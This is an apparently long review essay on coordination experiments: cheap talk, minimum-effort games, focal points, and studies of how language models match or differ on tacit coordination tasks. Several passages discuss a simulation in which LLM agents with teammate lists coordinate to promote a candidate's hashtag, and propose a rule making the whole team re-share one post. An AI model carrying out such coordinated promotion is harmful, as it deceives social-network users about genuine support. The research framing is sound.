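*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) studied risk using a game in which the safe option earned 800 points whatever the partner did. A player who intended to take it had no reason to care about the partner's choice, so Aumann's argument doesn't apply. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) repeated that game and added one in which the safe option earned 900 points if the partner took the risk and 700 otherwise. This gave a player who intended to play safe a motive to lie, as Aumann's argument requires. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) also used games that met this condition, but only one player sent a message, on paper.

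| Experiment | Who sent messages | Did players have a motive to lie? | Best outcome without messages | Best outcome with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | One player | No | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | Both players | No | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | Both players | No | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | Both players | Yes | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness | One player | Yes | 13–21% | 86% |

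Clark and colleagues' results appear to clearly support Aumann. In their game without a motive to lie, both players announced the risky option 148 times, and both followed through 137 of those times. In the game with a motive to lie, both announced it 130 times, and both followed through only 32 of those times.

But Charness found that players kept their promises and believed each other's even when they had a motive to lie. The payoffs don't easily explain why his results differ from Clark and colleagues'. In one of his three versions, players needed to be 7/8 sure of their partner, as in Clark and colleagues' second game, and 86% of pairs still reached the best outcome. Perhaps a single written message is clearer than two simultaneous ones on a screen. His players didn't simply feel bound by what they had written. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that he ran as a check, 79% of senders promised to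 cooperate, but only about one in ten of those did. When he made senders choose their action before writing the message, the results moved towards Aumann's prediction, which supports Farrell's point about timing.

Clark and colleagues tried a third game, in which players had every reason to be honest. If both players chose the safe option, each got 900, only 100 less than in the best outcome, and anyone who chose it did better if their partner did too. Slightly more than half the announcements were for the safe option. Players mostly did what they had announced, and many used the messages to secure the second-best outcome. Communication can therefore help people coordinate without leading them to the outcome they would all prefer.

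When people's interests partly overlap, the number of people who talk can also matter. If one of two diners announces a restaurant, both can go there, but if both announce at once, each may name their own favourite, and they still won't have settled on a restaurant.

### Why large groups did worst

The clearest failures come from an experiment by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each person chose an effort level from 1 to 7. Effort was costly, and the group's results depended on whoever made the least. In dollars, the payoff was

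0.60 + 0.20 × lowest effort in the group − 0.10 × own effort

| Own effort | If the lowest effort is 7 | If it is 4 | If it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | Not possible | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | Not possible | Not possible | $0.70 |

Everyone does best if all choose 7. But any level is an equilibrium if the whole group chooses it, because a player who raises their effort alone achieves nothing, and a player who reduces it lowers the result.

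*Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) describes experiments in which players chose effort levels from 1 to 7, and everyone earned the most if all chose 7. In groups of 14 to 16, most players were choosing 1 after ten rounds, earning 70 cents a round when they could have earned $1.30. Pairs playing the same game moved to 7. Large groups also reached 7 when the researchers removed the cost of effort, so that choosing 7 was never a disadvantage. The players in large groups therefore seem to have understood what they all wanted. The paper describes them as uncertain only about what the others would choose.

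A high choice is much harder to justify in a large group. If a player is choosing between 7 and 1 and thinks everyone else is choosing between the same two numbers, choosing 1 pays 70 cents for certain. Choosing 7 pays $1.30 if all the others choose 7 and 10 cents if even one of them doesn't, so it's worthwhile only if the chance that they all do is above one-half. In a pair, the player has to be more than 50% sure of one person. In a group of 15, a player who judges the other 14 independently has to be about 95% sure of each. Pairs also had the advantage of staying together from round to round, so a high choice could encourage the partner to make one next time.

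A group can fail even if most of its members aim high. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication* (Blume and Ortmann, 2007), groups of nine played the same game for eight rounds. About 80% of players chose 7 in the first round. But if each of a player's eight partners chooses 7 with probability 0.8, the chance that all eight do is only about 17%. In three of the four groups that couldn't send messages, one person chose 1 at the start and the others soon lowered their effort.

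### Did messages help larger groups?

Blume and Ortmann found that groups usually reached the best outcome when players could first signal their plans. In another eight groups, every player sent a number from 1 to 7 before each round to indicate what they planned to choose, and everyone then saw how many people had sent each number. By the end, a majority were choosing 7 in six of these groups, compared with none of the four without messages. With so few groups, the difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.061), though it is well established from other experiments that groups without messages fail to reach the best outcome.

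A majority choosing 7 isn't enough for the full payoff, since one low choice reduces everyone's. Only one of the eight groups earned the maximum in every round. Two failed to get a majority for 7, and one of those fell to the lowest level. Players in the worst-paid group with messages earned $3.90 each on average, less than those in any group that couldn't communicate. In the two groups without a majority for 7, many players announced 7 and then chose something lower.

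Aumann's argument applies to this game because every player wants the others to try harder, whatever they plan to do themselves. Most players were still truthful, and 86% of those who announced 7 in the first round chose it. The messages didn't change how many people chose 7 in that round, but they seem to have later helped groups recover from early low choices that would otherwise have pulled everyone's choices down.

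The effect of messages also depends on the game. In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling analysed players who think only a few steps ahead. They found that messages help in common-interest games where players benefit from each other's efforts and have more reason to try hard when others do. In some other games, two-way messages make players worse off.

### Does it help to know who is on your side?

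Chen and Chen, in *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection* (2011), tested whether belonging to the same group would raise effort without any discussion of the game. Players in pairs each chose an effort between 110 and 170, and received the lower of the two efforts minus three-quarters of their own. Both would do best by choosing 170, which would give them 42.5 tokens each, compared with 27.5 each if both chose 110. But a player who chose 170 when the partner chose 110 would lose 17.5 tokens, so choosing 170 over 110 required 75% confidence that the partner would also choose 170.

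Twelve people took part in each session and played 50 rounds, with a new random partner each time. In some sessions, each person drew a red or green card and then played only with people who had the same colour. In others, players with the same colour first spent ten minutes in an online chat working out whether Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky had painted each of two pictures. They couldn't use the chat to plan their efforts, because the game came later.

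The card alone had little effect. People who knew that their partners had the same colour chose about 9 points more than people in sessions without groups, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Those whose partners had the other colour chose about 11 points more, so the small rise probably had nothing to do with being on the same side.

The chat raised effort only when people later played with members of the group they had chatted with. These people chose effort levels about 24 points higher than those without groups, and all three of their sessions moved towards 170. Effort hardly changed among people who had the same kind of chat but then played with members of the opposite group.

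The difference emerged as the game went on, since first-round choices were about the same. The number of questions a person had asked was the only feature of the chats that predicted their effort towards fellow group members. Others in the chat answered 94% of the questions, so Chen and Chen suggest that people who had received help felt obliged to return it.

Their formal explanation is that a stronger identity makes people put more weight on a partner's earnings. This makes the higher choice less risky in this game, as it does in the stag hunt. If a player gives the partner's earnings a weight of α and their own a weight of 1 − α, they will choose 170 over 110 when they think the chance that the partner will also choose 170 is above 0.75(1 − α). That threshold falls from 75% when α is zero to 50% when α is one-third.

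Chen and Chen's estimates of α averaged 0.83 for people playing with their chat group, compared with 0.31 in the matching sessions without groups. Taken literally, 0.83 means that people cared almost five times as much about a stranger's earnings as about their own after chatting about modern art for ten minutes. The estimate probably also reflects other changes, such as growing trust or team reasoning, which the experiment can't separate from concern for others' earnings. It may also be higher because people who played within a group met the same five partners repeatedly, while those without groups had eleven. With only three sessions of each kind, the estimate is also imprecise.

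Drawing attention to the wrong identity can make things worse. *Which Hat to Wear?* (2014) found that people reminded of their ethnic identity were less likely to choose high effort in games like these. The labels showing each agent's model family, which split groups of language-model agents into clusters, may have had a similar effect.

Chen and Chen's experiment is the closest human parallel to telling agents who is on their side, and it suggests that a label alone isn't enough. But the parallel is loose. A red card contained no information about payoffs, which were the same for everyone, whereas the list in the campaign simulation identified the nine other accounts, out of 49, that were promoting the same candidate. The campaign agents were also told to coordinate and risked little by re-sharing a post, whereas in the minimum-effort game one person's low effort can waste everyone else's.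 The campaign agents' success therefore doesn't show that a list of names would be enough in a stag hunt.

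## How do people settle on one option among equals?

Schelling's respondents often chose the same station, number or square in a grid, even though agreeing on another option would have been just as good. Economists have since repeated his puzzles with money at stake to find out how people coordinate in this way. Their results also help show what a piece of information must do to serve as a focal point, and so whether "you share a goal" could be one.

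### Three ways to stand out

*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) distinguishes three ways an option can stand out. An option has primary salience if it comes to mind when a person has no reason to match anyone. Someone asked to name a day of the year might name their own birthday. An option has secondary salience if a person expects it to come to other people's minds, so someone trying to match a friend might name the friend's birthday. An option has Schelling salience if a rule singles it out and that rule seems obvious to people who are trying to match. The rule "take the first" would give 1 January, even if it is neither person's birthday.

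Secondary salience can involve more than one step. The economist John Maynard Keynes described a contest in which entrants picked the prettiest faces from a set of pictures, and the winner was whoever came closest to the average choice. He thought some people tried to guess what others would guess, rather than just which faces others liked.

Mehta and colleagues let some participants answer questions however they liked and rewarded others for giving the same answer as a partner. When asked to name any day of the year, only 6% of the first group wrote 25 December, compared with 44% of those trying to match, according to Rasmusen's *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games* (2017). At those rates, two people from the first group would both write Christmas Day about once in 280 attempts, and two people trying to match would do so about once in five. So the people trying to match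 weren't just writing down whatever came to mind.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) repeated the design in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* with open-ended tasks, such as naming a letter of the alphabet or any city in the world. Two people gave the same answer 31% of the time when they gained by matching and 4% when they gained by differing. The rate for people who could pick freely fell in between. People can apparently make their answers more or less alike as the situation requires, without communicating.

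The date question doesn't show how the people who wrote Christmas Day chose it. They may have followed a rule, such as "take the most famous date" (Schelling salience). Or they may have expected it to be the most common answer among people who weren't trying to match (secondary salience). With 365 dates to choose from, 6% could be enough to make it the most common. Ballestero and colleagues point out that the 1994 study couldn't distinguish between these two explanations.

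### Guessing what others will pick, or finding a rule

The two main theories each build on one of these. Cognitive hierarchy theory, which explains the choice of High in Hi-Lo by levels of reasoning, relies on secondary salience. When the options have names, its simplest players pick whatever appeals to them instead of choosing at random, and higher-level players choose the option they think is most popular.

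Team reasoning leads more naturally to Schelling salience. A team reasoner asks which rule would work best if both players followed it, and then follows it. Suppose two players have to pick the same city from Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. "Choose a capital" leaves four options, so players who follow it and then choose at random will match one time in four. "Choose the one that isn't a capital" leaves only Mannheim, so players who follow it always match. Neither player has to like Mannheim or think it would be anyone's first thought.

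This works only if both players use the same rule. Rasmusen imagines a game in which the players can coordinate on payoffs of 1, 99 or 100 each. They could choose 100 because it is the best option, or 1 because it is the most distinctive. Schelling's answer was that "any key that is mutually recognised as the key becomes the key". *Finding the key* (2006) defends this answer, which can seem evasive, as a sound but pragmatic theory of how rational players coordinate, without the deductive proofs that game theorists usually expect.

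### Why did Amsterdam and Nottingham point different ways?

Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested cognitive hierarchy theory against team reasoning in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some participants picked an option freely, some guessed what another person would pick, and some tried to match a partner. Cognitive hierarchy theory predicts that people trying to match will choose much as the guessers do. If they use team reasoning instead, they should favour an option that a rule singles out, even when few guessers choose it.

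The experiment in Amsterdam strongly supported team reasoning, and the one in Nottingham supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, give an example from each city:

| City | Options | Answer | Share of guessers | Share of those trying to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon, Madrid | Mannheim | 17% | 44% |
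| Nottingham | Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague, Rome | Paris | 51% | 61% |

Each list contains one city that isn't a capital. In Amsterdam, people trying to match chose that city far more often than the guessers did. In Nottingham, most people passed over the non-capital, Calais, and chose Paris, which the guessers already favoured. If the remaining answers fell evenly on the other four cities, two people trying to match would succeed about 27% of the time in Amsterdam and 41% in Nottingham, compared with 20% by chance. So, at least on these two lists, choosing the non-capital produced fewer matches than choosing the city the guessers favoured.

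Bardsley and colleagues used different lists in the two countries, which probably explains part of the difference between the cities. In Nottingham, all the players would have matched if everyone had followed the rule "choose the odd one out", but a player who expected half of the others to choose Paris had a good reason to choose it too. The Amsterdam list may have had no capital that stood out as clearly as Paris did, which would have made the odd one out more attractive.

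Most participants in each city reasoned the same way. Bardsley and colleagues saw this as a sign that people can recognise which kind of reasoning a problem calls for, an ability that neither theory explains. But the Dutch and English participants may simply have had different habits.

Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden found that people apply different rules to a short list than to an open question, so results from one may not carry over to the other. They had shown in 2014 that a single model of reasoning in levels couldn't fit three kinds of game played with the same options: those in which both players want to match, those in which both want to differ, and hide-and-seek. Vincent Crawford, who has done much to develop such models, replied that they shouldn't be applied to coordination games at all, because those games should be explained by team reasoning.

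### When people overlook a rule they could use

Gneezy and Rottenstreich are less impressed by people's skill at coordinating. They gave students in San Diego three cards, two with the names of American presidents and one with the name of a Chinese city, and offered two players $5 each if they chose the same card. The students shuffled the cards first, so two players couldn't match by both taking the top one.

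Some students tried to match a partner's choice of card. Others were also told to choose the card that an earlier participant had judged to be different from the rest. A separate group guessed which card a partner had picked freely.

| Options | City, when guessing | City, when trying to match | City, when looking for the different one | Chance that two players trying to match succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
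| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 46% | 64% | 87% | 47% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 51% | 38% | 92% | 33% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 16% | 22% | 80% | 34% |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | 76% | 74% | 94% | 58% |

When students tried to match each other's choices among three obscure names, James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and Tianjin, most chose the city. When the names were two famous presidents and Shanghai, they did no better than if they had chosen at random. The difficulty can't have been in seeing which card was different, because 92% of the students asked to find it chose Shanghai. Gneezy and Rottenstreich think famous names lead people to guess what others will pick, which doesn't help when several names are equally famous.

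Fame can't be the whole explanation, because Mannheim was a fairly popular choice in Amsterdam alongside four famous capitals, while Tianjin was an unpopular one in San Diego alongside two famous presidents. One possible reason is that the San Diego students who tried to match saw only one set of cards, while the Amsterdam experiment had fourteen questions, according to *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026), which used the same questions with language models. A series of lists that each contain an odd one out may suggest picking the odd one out as a rule, in a way that a single list doesn't.

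With the cards Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, the extra instruction raised the chance that two players would match from 33% to about 87%. The players learned only which rule to use and that their success depended on both of them using it. They still couldn't talk, and nobody told them which card to choose.

### How much can a small difference in payoffs matter?

In all these experiments, the players gained the same amount whichever option they matched on. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested what happens when the gains are unequal. In one game, players imagined trying to choose the same place as a student at the University of Chicago, either the Sears Tower or the AT&T Building. The instructions, published in a web appendix, had one version with equal payoffs and one with unequal payoffs.

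People coordinated well on prominent names when the payoffs were equal. The names lost much of their effect when each player did slightly better under a different option. In games with two options, a payoff difference of as little as 2% could make players match less often than if they had chosen at random.

This result would have surprised Schelling, who wrote that "beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal". He thought players would accept whichever option stood out, even if it favoured the other side, because they would lose much more by failing to agree.

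To see how a small difference can do such damage, suppose A and B choose between a famous tower and an ordinary one:

| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both go to the famous tower | 100 | 102 |
| Both go to the ordinary tower | 102 | 100 |
| They go to different towers | 0 | 0 |

If both ignored the extra 2, they would go to the famous tower and meet. But the difference gives each of them something else to think about. Suppose A thinks that B will go to B's own favourite, the famous tower, with probability p. A expects 100p from going there and 102(1 − p) from going to the ordinary tower, so A should give way to B if

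100p > 102(1 − p), or p > 0.505

A therefore gives way and goes to B's favourite tower if A thinks B is even slightly more likely than not to follow B's own interest. If B reasons the same way and goes to A's favourite, they miss each other. If both think one step further, each expects the other to give way and goes to their own favourite, so they miss each other again. They meet only if one gives way and the other doesn't.

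If a share s of the people on each side give way, the chance that two players meet is 2s(1 − s). This is at most one-half, which is what two players get if each tosses a coin. It falls to 37.5% if three-quarters of people give way, so two considerate players can do worse than two who toss coins.

The size of the difference also matters. If the better option paid 200 instead of 102, A would give way only if p were above two-thirds, so a player who put p at 0.6 would insist at 200 but give way at 102. Crawford and colleagues found that the pattern of failures changed with the size of the payoff difference, in ways that suggested this sort of reasoning in levels. In their version, players use names only to break ties between options with equal payoffs.

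Experiments have confirmed that conflicts of interest weaken focal points considerably, but players still make some use of prominent options when their interests differ. Parravano and Poulsen reported in 2015 that, when payoffs were equal, focal points worked better as the stakes rose. When everyone's interests match perfectly, groups that decide together choose the prominent option more often than individuals do, but they lose some of this advantage when there is a serious conflict.

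For agents that share a goal, near-identical payoffs may therefore be much less helpful than identical ones. For example, two campaign agents might both want the team to promote a single post, but each slightly prefer its own. They care far more about promoting the same post than about which one it is, and one may be better known. But they will still split their efforts if each tries to accommodate the other or each holds out for its own. Telling them, truthfully, that they share a goal won't prevent this, because it doesn't determine whose post to promote. However, these experiments tested people who chose only once. Agents that act repeatedly and can see each other's choices may notice the split and correct it.

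### What must a clue do to work as a focal point?

A clue has to single out one option, or at least very few. All the players must notice it, and each must expect the others to notice it.

Suppose a clue marks m of n equally good options. Each player follows it with probability f, choosing evenly among the marked options, and otherwise chooses evenly among the rest. If they do this independently, two players match with probability

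f²/m + (1 − f)²/(n − m)

| Fountains among ten meeting places | How often each player follows the clue | Chance that they meet |
|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 81% |
| One | 50% | 28% |
| Three | 90% | 27% |

A clue that marks three places and that almost everyone follows works about as badly as a clue that marks one place and that only half the players follow.

People don't always follow a clue they notice. Most real choices involve several clues, and a player who sees more than one has to guess which the partner will use. The students choosing among Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai seem to have failed at this step. Nearly all of them could have found the odd one out, and each could have worked out that the others could too, but they apparently didn't expect each other to treat it as the answer. So the condition about expectations must be that each player expects the others to act on the clue,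 not just notice it.

### Is "you share a goal" a focal point?

For the ten-places game it isn't, even if a loudspeaker announces it to both agents, because it applies equally to every place.

A list of names does better, because an agent on a social network has to choose whom to support as well as what to do. In Orlando and colleagues' small simulation, each campaign agent could interact with 49 other accounts, and its prompt named the nine that were its teammates. The prompts therefore singled out one group of ten from the more than ten billion that could be formed from 50 accounts. The order to coordinate also gave each agent some reason to think that its teammates had similar instructions. If the problem was to settle on a group of accounts that would all support one another, the list met the conditions for a focal point reasonably well.

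Disclosing teammates' identities works much less well for choosing an action, because it doesn't single one out. Suppose two campaign agents each want to promote the same third account, and each picks one at random. A list of teammates narrows their choice from 49 accounts to nine, but this raises their chance of agreeing from about 2% to only about 10%. Choosing the same post is harder still, since each account may have written several. In the simulation, disclosure increased re-sharing of the same posts much less than re-sharing of teammates' posts in general.

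Even the choice of whom to support may not have been a coordination problem. People go to a focal point, such as a fountain, because they expect to find someone there. A campaign agent that re-shares a teammate's post, however, spreads the hashtag whether or not anyone else does the same. It could use the list to find out which accounts were worth promoting, without considering what its teammates would do.

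An experiment could separate these explanations by giving an agent the list and telling it in its prompt either that its teammates have the same list, or that they have no list and don't know who is on the team. If the list works as a focal point, the agent should support its teammates less in the second case, because it has less reason to expect them to favour the same group. If the list is just useful information about who is promoting the candidate, the agent should behave much the same in both cases.

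A designer could make the list single out one action by adding a short instruction, such as "Re-share the newest post by the first teammate on your list." If the names came in the same order in every prompt, nearly the whole team would promote the same post. The exception would be the first agent, which isn't on its own list and so would promote the second agent's post. Agents might adopt such a rule without being told, as people do when they choose the upper left corner of a grid, which is why the San Diego students had to shuffle their cards.

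## Do language models find the same options salient?

Language models that try to match each other usually succeed more often than people do. But they also give similar answers when nobody asks them to match, and they often settle on different options from people. The evidence comes mainly from two studies. One gave language models the questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham, and the other compared models that gained by matching, models that gained by differing and models free to answer as they liked.

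### Measuring agreement

Both studies use the coordination index, which is the chance that two randomly chosen members of a group gave the same answer. If n players answer a question and mⱼ of them choose option j, then

coordination index = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose ten players choose from five cities. Six choose Paris, two Berlin, one Rome and one Prague. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw a first and a second player. Both players chose Paris in 6 × 5 = 30 of these draws and Berlin in 2 × 1 = 2, so the index is 32/90, or about 36%.

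Aharon and colleagues multiply the index by the number of options, which makes questions with different numbers of options easier to compare. Random choice then scores about 1, and perfect agreement on a five-option question scores 5. The ten players above score 1.78.

The index measures only how concentrated the answers are, so a group that always chose Berlin out of habit would get the same perfect score as one that always chose it through reasoning.

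### Models on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the 14 questions from each city. The models did the same tasks as people: free choice, guessing and matching. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. The main results cover seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, which anyone can download and run.

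The table shows average scores for people, for three large Llama models pooled together, and for two large Qwen models pooled together.

| Questions and task | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, free choice | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guessing | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, matching | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, free choice | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guessing | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
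| Nottingham, matching | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Models from the same family matched each other about as often as people did, or more often. But people's scores rose far more when they tried to match. Compared with free choice, their scores rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, while neither model family's rose by more than 0.3. Most of the models' agreement was already present when they chose freely.

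It also depended on the models being related. When the researchers pooled all seven, the models remained competitive in Amsterdam, but people clearly did better in Nottingham. A few questions account for the largest gaps or show most plainly how the choices differed:

| Options | What people mostly chose when guessing | What models tended to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | Two different answers |
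| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Whichever came first |
| 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981, 2000 | 2000 | Often 1979 |
| Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy | Money | Chocolate, or a spread of answers |

The models often chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list. This is a good rule, since two players who both used it would always match, but few people in Nottingham would have thought of it. Choosing the first option is also a good rule if both players see the options in the same order, but the researchers had shuffled them.

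On the question about prizes, people trying to match scored 4.33, which means two of them would agree about 87% of the time. The models scored 2.71 when trying to match and 2.80 when choosing freely, so trying to match didn't help them.

### Would a model match a person?

A high score among models doesn't mean that they would match people. Aharon and colleagues also told models to choose the option most unlike the others. The models then mostly chose Ontario, the only Canadian province among four American states, from the list of places, and often chose "win nothing" from the list of prizes. They agreed with each other more, but wouldn't have matched a person who chose Florida or money.

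The researchers tested mixed groups by combining people's answers with those of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B. With the basic instructions for matching, the mixed groups scored lower than human-only groups, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham.

These figures understate the problem, because many pairs in a mixed group are still two people or two models. If the group is half people and half models, a quarter of the pairs are two people, a quarter are two models and half are mixed. The Nottingham group scored about 2.18 − 0.87 = 1.31. Two people score 2.18, and two models can't do worse than chance on average, which is 1. For the group to average 1.31, the mixed pairs can have scored at most about 1.03. A person paired with GPT-oss-120B would therefore have matched it on these questions about as often as if both had chosen at random.

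The result was better in another game, the Bargaining Table, in which two players each have a square on a nine-by-nine board scattered with discs of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to themselves or the other player. If they agree on a disc, the player it was assigned to gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. When Aharon and colleagues combined GPT-oss-120B's choices with people's choices from an earlier experiment, the two sides earned about 61 points in total, compared with 51 for two people. A simple program that assigned each disc to the nearest player did better still, earning 66 to 76 points with people. The model and people seem to have used distance on the board in much the same way, unlike the appeal of Saturday night.

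### Did more reasoning help?

Aharon and colleagues found that more reasoning did not clearly improve coordination in the two GPT-oss models and sometimes made it worse. These models have low, medium and high settings for how much they reason before answering. Earlier research on focal points suggests that people, in contrast, coordinate better after thinking harder about a problem.

The models' written reasoning suggests why. GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in the shuffled list. When the question about years asked it to think like someone from Nottingham, it often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year. This is a better reason than being a prime number, but people still mostly chose 2000. A longer argument gives a player more chances to find a clever reason that its partner won't share. Both players also have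 to stop reasoning at the same point, and they can't work out where that is by reasoning more.

### What the "culture" prompt changed

Aharon and colleagues tried three additions to the instructions. Telling models to choose the most distinctive option had little effect overall, as did giving them a list of ways an option can stand out. The third addition, which they call "culture", worked better. They told the model that it was from Nottingham (or Amsterdam), that its partner was a human from the same city, and that it should choose the activity or object they would both like.

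With the new prompt, Llama's score in the matching task rose from 2.24 to 2.59 in Amsterdam and from 2.50 to 2.66 in Nottingham. Qwen's rose from 1.92 to 2.80 in Amsterdam and from 2.14 to 2.31 in Nottingham. The improvement was largest where the missing cue was an ordinary preference. Nearly all the models now chose Saturday night, and their score for that question reached 4.74 out of 5. The prompt didn't help with the list of places, where they still failed to settle on Florida.

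The prompt also brought models closer to people. In the mixed groups, the loss from adding GPT-oss-120B fell from 0.54 to 0.09 in Amsterdam and from 0.87 to 0.49 in Nottingham.

Knowing who their partner was may not fully explain why the models did better, because the prompt changed several things at once, including which preferences the model should use. The free-choice version didn't mention a partner, yet it raised Qwen's score in Amsterdam from 1.77 to 2.98, a larger rise than in the matching task. At least part of the benefit must therefore have come from a clearer rule for choosing, like the one the San Diego students used when they learned to look for the odd one out.

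### When models gain by matching or by differing

Multiple-choice lists can supply their own cues, such as the order of the options. Ballestero and colleagues avoided this by asking open questions. They had 301 people and 16 language models name one example from each of twelve categories: professional athletes, car manufacturers, cities, colours, diseases, flowers, foods, shapes, letters, months, positive numbers and character traits.

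In the picking treatment, any valid answer would do. In the coordination treatment, participants gained by matching a partner's answer, and in the divergence treatment they gained by giving a different one. People could earn a dollar, while the models' instructions only mentioned a reward. The researchers asked each model every question 50 times per treatment and collected 28,800 answers in November 2025. The models could not see their earlier answers.

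| Pair | Free choice | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | About 9% |

Copies of one model agreed more than twice as often as people when trying to match. They also agreed far more often than people when trying to differ. Pairs of different models chosen at random were worse than copies at matching and better at differing, but people were better at differing than either kind of pair.

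A reward for matching raised agreement by similar amounts: 17 percentage points for people, 14 for copies of one model and 16 for different models. The relative increase was much larger for people, whose agreement more than doubled.

These averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Free choice | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% |
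| DeepSeek-R1 | 65% | 75% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 81% | 32% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89% | 79% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% | 93% |

Gemma 3 27B gave almost the same answers whatever the reward, so it was one of the best at matching and very poor at differing. Claude 4 Sonnet responded strongly to the reward for differing, but its copies agreed less when they were trying to match than when they weren't. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Phi-4 also matched less often when rewarded for matching. Twelve of the 16 models moved in the expected direction. All 16 are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the pattern matters more than their exact scores.

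### Why copies find it hard to differ

If a program always gives the same answer to the same prompt, two copies of it will match every time, so they get the highest possible payoff when they need to match and the lowest when they need to differ. To differ reliably, they need either randomness or a difference between them.

The models had alternatives available. When Ballestero and colleagues told them to list a hundred valid answers (or as many as existed) and then choose one at random, two copies agreed only 12% of the time, compared with 27% in the divergence treatment. Without that instruction, the models often looked for an obscure answer, which a copy following the same reasoning will tend to find too.

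The researchers also varied the models' temperature, which controls how much chance affects their output. Copies agreed more in all three treatments at the lowest temperature. They agreed less at the highest, which made it easier to differ but harder to match.

Giving the models different personas had a similar effect. Each model answered as 50 of the human participants, using their age, gender, ethnicity, occupation and education. This brought agreement closer to human levels in every treatment, but models with personas still matched more often than people and were worse at differing. When two different models were paired, personas made them match less often but did not make them better at differing. A team of models given varied personas may therefore lose some tacit coordination without getting better at dividing up the work.

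### How different were the favourite answers?

Even when they were trying to match, models and people had the same favourite answer for only four of the twelve questions: blue, rose, pizza and honesty. Some of the other differences were large:

| Question | People's most common answer | Models' most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Car manufacturer | Ford (47%) | Toyota (98%) |
| City | New York (50%) | Paris (53%) |
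| Shape | Square (49%) | Circle (63%) |
| Letter | A (73%) | E (50%) |
| Month | November (36%) | January (51%) |
| Positive number | 2 (33%) | 1 (79%) |

All the people lived in the United States, which may explain Ford and New York. They also took part on 24 November, which probably made November stand out. The models had no such date in their instructions. (They may have chosen E because it is the most common letter in English, but almost as many chose A, so two models still missed each other about half the time.)

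Despite these differences, a person and a randomly chosen model would have matched an estimated 30% or so of the time, based on the five most common answers to each question. Two people matched almost exactly as often. The models' favourite answer was often a popular second choice among people, and on questions where both favoured the same answer, such as the rose when asked for a flower, the models chose it more consistently than people did.

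So models and people can share enough cues to match each other as often as people match among themselves on one set of questions, but no more often than chance on another. The open questions mostly have a few famous answers, while the Nottingham lists sometimes require a sense of which option a particular group of people would find obvious. Neither group knew it would be paired with the other, so an actual mixed pair might do better or worse.

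### Does it help to know who the partner is?

Ballestero and colleagues also tested whether models coordinate differently when told more about their partner. The normal instructions told models that "another LLM" (a large language model) would answer the same question. A second version described the partner as another person, and a third as "another person, who is using an identical copy of you". This experiment provides some of the closest controlled evidence on what happens when a language model learns who its partner is.

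The researchers predicted in advance that models would do better if they knew they were facing a copy. In the coordination treatment, telling models this raised agreement by an average of 1.7 percentage points (standard error 1.4), while telling them they were facing a person raised it by 0.9 points (standard error 1.1). Neither change was statistically significant. The results are consistent with a small benefit from knowing the partner is a copy, but a benefit of more than about five points is unlikely.

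In their written reasoning, the models often described the partner as a copy or a person, as the instructions had, so they hadn't simply ignored the information. Models facing a copy also wrote less about what would come to the partner's mind and more about which answer would be natural in a coordination problem.

The effect may have been small because the information didn't favour any answer. If A is certain that its partner will choose exactly as it does, every other city is as safe a choice as Paris. Learning that the partner is a copy should make A more confident of a match without giving it much reason to change its answer. Telling A "you share a goal" has the same weakness.

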